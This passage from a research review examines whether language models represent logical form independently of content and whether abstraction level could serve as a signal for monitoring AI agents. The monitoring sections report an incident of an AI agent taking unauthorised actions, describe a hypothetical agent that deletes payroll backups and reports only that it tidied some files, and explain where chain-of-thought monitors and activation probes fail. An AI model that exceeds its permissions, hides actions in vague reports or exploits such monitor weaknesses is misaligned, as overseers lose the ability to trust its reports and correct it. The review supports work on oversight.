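The first part pulls the prediction towards h⁺, and the second pushes it away from h⁻. The researchers take h⁺ from the letter version of the same argument if the model judged that version correctly. Otherwise, they use another letter argument that the model judged correctly, preferably one with the same form, but if not, any with the same validity. They steer the layers where valid and invalid letter arguments differ most.

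An Abstractor could do well in this training by ignoring most of an argument's form. It could predict whether the argument is valid, then output roughly the average hidden state of valid or invalid letter arguments. Blending in that state would steer the model towards the predicted answer.

Three of the paper's results fit this explanation. In English, all six steered models were more accurate on arguments with words than the unsteered models were on arguments with letters. Qwen2.5-7B judged 83% of the letter arguments correctly without steering and about 96% of the word arguments correctly with steering. If steering only had the same effect as replacing words with letters, accuracy should not rise much above 83%. Maraia and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to reduced noise, but the validity labels could also explain it.

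The researchers also trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them. Accuracy rose to about 100% in the high-resource languages, so the choice of Abstractor almost completely determined the model's answer. Probes could predict validity from the unsteered hidden states with about 95% accuracy in English, close to the accuracy of the steered models.

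Even if Abstractors mainly supply answers, the probe result suggests that Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states contain information about validity that the model fails to use, since it was right only about 80% of the time without steering. But the probe may have learned to recognise particular forms. The English dataset has 2,780 syllogisms but only 24 logical forms, or about 116 examples of each. The train-test split balanced valid and invalid arguments but did not keep forms separate, so the same forms could appear in both sets.

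Fu, He and colleagues (2026) showed that recognising forms is enough to solve this kind of task. Their system identifies each argument's form and looks it up in a table of the 24 classically valid ones. It earned a perfect score on the English task in a competition on content effects organised by SemEval, a yearly series of contests for language-processing systems. Such a system is independent of content in one sense, because it recognises a form whatever the words, but because it relies on a stored list of valid forms, it can't determine whether a new form is valid.

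The transfer to other languages doesn't settle the question, because the English-trained validity probe also lost little accuracy in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. Steering also didn't improve logical reasoning more generally. On a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, it lowered accuracy in formal logic and abstract algebra, though by less than in factual subjects.

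The paper's ablations vary the strength of steering but do not separate abstraction from a predicted answer. Several experiments could do so:

| Experiment | If Abstractors supply an abstraction | If they supply an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each target with the average state of valid or invalid letter arguments, using a probe to choose | Steering works less well | Steering works about equally well |
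| Use the target from a different form with the same validity | Steering works less well | Steering works about equally well |
| Ask which of several conclusions follows from the premises | Steering helps to choose the right one | Steering helps little |

Researchers should also test each Abstractor on whole argument forms left out of its training, to find out whether it has only memorised forms. It would also be useful to train each Abstractor on the letter version of the same argument, even when the model misjudges it, and to drop the part of the training that pushes valid and invalid arguments apart. Any remaining improvement would show how much steering can achieve without the labels. The fixed vector from Bertolazzi and colleagues suggests that some would remain, since it reduced the content effect without carrying an answer for each argument.

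### Do models represent relations independently of content?

Other studies have looked for content-independent representations that models form without steering. Many focus on attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention block. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that heads in the early layers of Llama 3 70B turn tokens into variables based on how the tokens relate to one another. In "cup dog cup", for example, both "cup" tokens would become A and "dog" would become B. Heads in the middle layers then predict the next variable in the pattern, and later heads retrieve the word it stands for.

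*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports three similar heads in the first layer of another model. Swapping their outputs between prompts with different patterns had the effect expected if the heads carried variables instead of words. This is better evidence of content independence than a high score on syllogisms, because it identifies what the heads pass to the rest of the model.

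Models do not seem to have such representations for every relation. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) tested whether attention heads represent a relation the same way when the prompt format changes. For antonyms, they gave Llama 3.1 models examples such as "big → small" in English, in French and as multiple-choice questions. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to score how well each head's outputs grouped the prompts by relation, regardless of format.

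The best head scored 0.75 for verbal relations such as antonym and category, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The 70-billion-parameter model still answered correctly 98% of the time on known lists ("Monday → Tuesday") and 62% of the time when it had to pick the item before or after an asterisk. It evidently solved these tasks without a shared representation of "next" that the method could find.

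The researchers connect this to the model's poor performance with unfamiliar alphabets. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj", and the same rule applies when the alphabet is reordered. The model got 35% of such questions right with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of order and none with ten. But the researchers acknowledge that their method could have missed a nonlinear representation. The tasks may also differ too much, since finding the day after Monday and finding the word to the right of an asterisk have less in common than finding antonyms in English and in French.

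A model may have a content-independent representation but rely on something else to answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the heads that represented relations most consistently across formats with the heads that had the largest effect on the model's answers. In each of the four models tested, at most four heads were in the top 20 of both groups.

They added up the outputs of the consistent heads to make "concept vectors", and those of the influential heads to make "function vectors". They then steered Llama 3.1 70B towards antonyms in prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations. For the word "salty", a concept vector taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The function vector from the same questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice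 answers begin with one. Concept vectors therefore transfer better between formats, but they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They can strengthen an abstraction the model is already using, but do not seem able to make it start the task.

### Training models to use abstractions

Developers can also teach a model to ignore content by training it on abstract examples. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the real categories. The model reached 96.3% accuracy, with a content effect of 2.15 points. In *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) compared several approaches, including steering and chain of thought, and got their best results from fine-tuning that included symbolic abstractions. That method also had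 other components, so the abstractions may not fully explain the results.

Such small content effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated what the competition would measure for a model with no content effect at all. If the model has accuracy *a* and the test has *N* arguments of each kind, the expected result is about

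200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

With about 48 arguments of each kind, an unbiased model with 98% accuracy would appear to have a content effect of 2.3 points. An unbiased model as accurate as Li and colleagues' model would appear to have an effect of 3.1 points, which is more than they measured. Only four submissions to the English task had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would appear to have. A strong commercial model in Li and colleagues' study made one mistake on the 191 arguments, so short syllogisms are no longer a demanding test for the best models.

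Abstraction may be more useful on problems where a model can't succeed by recognising a few forms. *AbstRaL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach models to solve school-level mathematics problems in abstract terms before using the specific details. The training made the models more robust to changes in the problems' surface details and also helped on reasoning tasks outside the training material.

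Kartáč and colleagues instead separate the abstraction from the reasoning. In their system, a small Qwen3 model translates each sentence into a logical formula, and a conventional theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The table compares this with two alternatives on their validation set:

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the original argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
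| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Model translates, prover judges the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

Writing the argument as formulas did not help the model judge it. The formulas still named their categories with ordinary words such as "computer", so they did not hide the content. The prover's part of the reasoning does not depend at all on what the names mean.

The formulas also show exactly what the prover used to reach its answer, but they can differ in meaning from the original argument. In one case, the model translated "not composed of computers" as a new category, "noncomputer". The prover could not connect this to the premise about computers, so it rejected a valid argument.

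## Could reading abstraction level help to monitor a model?

No published monitor appears to use concreteness, specificity or content independence to detect misbehaviour. Ghosh and Jiang, for example, built their concreteness probes to study how models represent words. But a monitor could use abstraction level in at least three ways. It could flag vague text that a model writes while its hidden states carry specific content, separate the plans in a model's reasoning from the details, or flag answers that are too general to check. To be worthwhile, such a monitor would have to improve on existing ones, which read the model's text or probe its hidden states for a particular danger.

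### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A second model can monitor an AI system by reading its chain of thought for signs of trouble. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which an AI agent took unauthorised actions. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

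Such a monitor depends on how faithfully the stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites studies in which models often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. One of them, from 2023, found that faithfulness varied by task and often declined as models became more capable. However, a broad evaluation from 2025 found the reasoning of leading models fairly easy to monitor. These findings can both be true because a model may omit a hint that swayed its answer but still write out its steps when it can't solve a problem without doing so.

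In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) scored models' reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Leading models scored well on both measures when tested on hard benchmarks. The researchers caution that the scores describe models' default behaviour, not the behaviour of a model trying to avoid detection.

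More recent models seem harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although the company still finds the reasoning legible and informative. The companies are hard to compare because they mostly rely on their own private tests. If this trend continues, signals from hidden states will become more valuable.

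### Probes for cyberattacks

Google already uses probes as monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the results when it deployed probes in the public version of Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of the text.

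| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short harmful request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses a harmful request in a very long input | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses a conversation that turns harmful over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

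The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages its scores over all tokens, and a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. A monitor that averaged concreteness over a long chain of thought would have the same weakness as the linear probe.

The selected probe made slightly more errors overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Combining the two gave the best results, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini, although the margins of error were wide.

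Probes can also work while a model is writing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token as the model processes it, so they can flag harm in the middle of an answer. It notes that accuracy is difficult because defensive and offensive security work can look very similar.

These probes are trained on examples of the danger itself. Abstraction level is a less direct signal, since both harmful and harmless plans can be general or specific.

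### How many flags would be right?

Real cases of misbehaviour are usually rare, so even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores for real and harmless cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that catches 80% of real cases will then also flag about 17% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases are real:

- the probe catches 80 of the 100 real cases
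- it also flags about 1,640 of the 9,900 harmless ones
- the share of flags that are right is 80 / (80 + 1,640), or about 4.7%

If only 1 case in 1,000 is real, the share falls to about 0.5%.

Because attacks are so rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. The probe they selected flags 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and catches 91% of short harmful ones. At those rates, about 57% of flags would be correct if 1 request in 100 were harmful, and about 12% if 1 in 1,000 were. Both percentages would be lower if many of the harmless requests were about security.

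A probe whose flags are right only 5% of the time can still help reviewers choose what to examine more closely. In the first example, a reviewer would read about 1,720 cases instead of 10,000 and still see 80 of the 100 real ones. But a flag from such a probe is not sufficient evidence of misconduct by itself.

### Vague text and specific hidden states

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's payroll backups and then reports that it "tidied up some files". A monitor might notice that the report is much less specific than the hidden states behind it:

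mismatch = specificity of the hidden states − specificity of the text

The monitor would need to measure specificity rather than concreteness. The report is vague because "files" is a broader category than "payroll backups", though the two are about equally tangible. Much of what software agents do is intangible anyway. The specificity score would have to work across subjects, and the studies of hierarchy have found no direction that provides one.

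Even with a good score, honest text would often produce a mismatch. A model that writes "I fixed the bug" after reading 2,000 lines of code may well have details of the code in its hidden states, but a summary omits them. Hidden states can also contain more than the output when there is nothing to hide, as they did when Ghosh and Jiang asked models to rate nouns.

A reviewer also couldn't tell from the mismatch what the text left out. A probe for something specific, such as data deletion, would be more informative. A mismatch score would be most useful for omissions that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

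### Do people lie in less concrete language?

Psychologists have proposed a similar cue for detecting human lies. According to the theory of reality monitoring, memories of real events contain more details of sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones. The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars avoid details that someone could check. Both suggest that lies should be less concrete or less specific than true statements.

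The evidence that concreteness can help detect deception is poor. *Detecting deceptive communication through linguistic concreteness* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) applied eight measures of concreteness to six datasets, including hotel reviews and people's plans for the weekend. The measures could distinguish lies from true statements better than chance, but whether the lies were more or less concrete depended on the measure and the context. *Linguistic concreteness of statements of true and false intentions* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2023) analysed statements from six earlier experiments with a combined sample of 528. Neither the Brysbaert norms nor a measure based on types of words showed the expected difference between true and false statements, and the researchers concluded that the technique is not viable for detecting false intentions.

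In other studies, lies were sometimes more concrete than true statements and sometimes less. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) also used the Brysbaert norms. It found that lies were less concrete in 1,640 statements about people's plans but more concrete in 2,500 statements of opinion. *Truth or lie* (Sarzynska-Wawer, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that lies were more concrete in nearly 1,500 Polish statements about divisive issues, though its classifier, which combined several features of the language, was right only 60% of the time. A monitor would therefore need to identify the kind of statement before it could determine whether high or low concreteness was suspicious.

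Cues to deception may also reflect how researchers collect their data. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people argue for claims they believed and claims they didn't, such as that camels store water in their humps. Commonly used language cues were almost unrelated to whether people believed what they wrote, and classifiers that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments.

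The measures may be partly to blame. Yeomans, in *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*, tested many of them on advice and plans written by 9,780 people and found that several hardly measured concreteness there. Yeomans also points out that neither Kleinberg and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues, in an earlier version of their study, checked whether their measures were valid. A better measure, perhaps one based on hidden states, might reveal a relationship that these studies missed. But so far, concreteness has not proved to be a general sign of lying. Even if it had, the result might not apply to language models, because reality monitoring is a theory about human memory.

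A weak cue would also add little to a good monitor. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. They contrast this with earlier research in which single language cues had an accuracy of only 55.2%. That lower accuracy corresponds to a cue that differs by 0.26 standard deviations between lies and true statements.

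Suppose a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 gained an extra cue of this strength whose errors were completely independent of its own. For normally distributed scores, the separations combine like the sides of a right triangle:

combined separation = √(1.81² + 0.26²) ≈ 1.83

Here 1.81 is the separation that gives an AUROC of 0.90, which the cue would raise only to 0.902. With the threshold set to catch 80% of real cases, false alarms among the 9,900 harmless cases would fall from about 1,640 to about 1,600. An abstraction score would have to be much stronger than this to be worth adding.

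### Plans and details in a chain of thought

A long chain of thought mixes plans, such as "I need access to the database", with details, such as the exact command to run. If a monitor could tell them apart, a reviewer could read the plans first and then check whether the details carry them out. The monitor would need to detect a step's level within the plan, which is different from how general its words are. For example, "Delete the backups" might be the whole plan in one task and a minor detail in another.

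The closest evidence comes from Dawes and colleagues, whose probes partly predicted the depth of steps in mathematical solutions. But a language model had labelled the depths by reading the solutions, so a monitor that reads the text could presumably recover them without a probe.

A probe would be more useful if the model formed a plan without writing it down. A chain of thought that included every command but not the reason for them would have low coverage, as Emmons and colleagues define it. The probe would then have to detect the plan from hidden states alone, and no result on tree depth comes close to showing that this is possible.

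Content independence could help to check a model's reasoning, since probes can often detect from hidden states whether a syllogism is valid, even when the model's answer is wrong. But such a probe detects validity rather than abstraction level.

### Answers that are too general to check

If someone asks an AI agent which tests it ran and it replies "the relevant ones", the answer may be true but nobody can check it. To catch this, a monitor needs to measure how specific the answer is compared with what the question calls for. It can get most of this from the text, for instance by counting names, dates, places and quantities.

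Language models already use such cues when they judge whether people are lying. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), when models mentioned specific detail in their reasoning, they were right 57% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. But they relied on it too much. One group of 67 reviews lacked detail, and the models classified them all as deceptive, although 13 were truthful. A separate specificity score could make this bias worse.

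A general answer is also the honest one when a model lacks the details. A monitor can test for this by asking a follow-up question and looking at the probabilities the model gives to more specific answers. If someone asks what is at the bird feeder and the model's answer is "a bird", the monitor could ask for the species. A probability of 0.9 for "robin" would mean that the model had a more specific answer available, while equal probabilities for "robin" and "sparrow" would suggest uncertainty. Adding up probabilities through a hierarchy, as Boggust and colleagues do, would extend this test to larger sets of answers. The test requires no abstraction direction, and a person can check the follow-up answer.

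Two findings about concrete wording offer little support for monitoring a model by its abstraction level. Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, found that more concrete prompts went with fewer fabricated claims in 15 older models. This preliminary result concerns the questions people ask, so it doesn't show that vague answers are less accurate. In 2019, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated an earlier experiment on whether concrete wording makes statements more believable. It raised people's belief in trivia statements by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so it may do little to make false answers more convincing to a human reviewer.

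### Is it worth trying?

The best argument for trying is that it would take little extra work. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so adding one more direction to a system that already runs probes would require almost no extra computation. Researchers can fit a concreteness direction using existing word ratings, without any examples of misbehaviour, which are hard to collect. The score would also be easy to interpret, because people can compare it with the scores of familiar words such as *banana* and *justice*.

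A hidden-state score would also depend less on the model's written reasoning, which matters if that reasoning is becoming less informative. The score would still depend partly on the written reasoning, because hidden states also reflect the text so far.

However, abstraction level varies with subject and style. A contract will usually score as more abstract than a recipe, whether or not either is honest. A monitor that flags sudden shifts could therefore raise a false alarm when the topic changes. Context can also change what a direction measures. For example, Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction reversed during a conversation. Anyone using such a monitor would need to check regularly that its direction still orders words correctly by abstraction level in the kind of text being monitored.

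Most of the main studies of concreteness and hierarchy, including those by Ghosh and Jiang and by Dawes and colleagues, used open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. The results may not carry over to the leading commercial models. The developers of those models could test this, since they have access to the hidden states.

### Testing whether it adds anything to the text

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions. Researchers could measure the value of an abstraction score in the same way, by testing how much it improves a monitor that already reads the text.

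They could have an AI agent carry out software tasks, log every action, and ask it for a report. In some runs, they would instruct it to leave one important action out. The log would show exactly what was missing. They would also vary how general the reports were:

| | Nothing important missing | One important action missing |
|---|---|---|
| **General report** | "I changed two settings and deleted a folder." | "I changed two settings." |
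| **Specific report** | Names both settings and the folder | Names both settings but omits the folder |

With equal numbers of general and specific reports in each column, a monitor couldn't succeed just by flagging vague language. The researchers would then compare four monitors:

1. a language model that reads the report and the chain of thought
2. the same model with a specificity score calculated from the text
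3. the same model with the text score and a score from the hidden states
4. the same model with the text score and a hidden-state score for an unrelated property, such as word frequency

They would fit the specificity direction on separate words before the experiment, choose every threshold on one set of tasks, and then test the monitors on different kinds of task with several prompt wordings. The main comparison is between the second and third monitors, which shows what the hidden states add to the text. The fourth monitor shows whether any extra score would have helped as much.

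With 5,000 complete reports, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 50 false alarms. Suppose there were also 500 reports with an omission, and the second monitor caught 300 of them. If the third caught 50 that the second missed, and missed 20 that the second caught, it would catch 330, or 66% instead of 60%. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If instead 1 report in 100 had an omission, the share of flagged reports that actually had one would rise from about 38% to 40%.

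The researchers should also train an ordinary probe to distinguish reports with omissions from reports without them. If it detected more omissions than the specificity direction did, developers who had such reports to train on would have little reason to use abstraction level. The specificity direction could still be useful for kinds of omission missing from the ordinary probe's training data, so the test set should include some. It should also include omissions that the model made without instructions, if there are enough of them, because a model may have different hidden states when it is told to leave something out than when it does so on its own.
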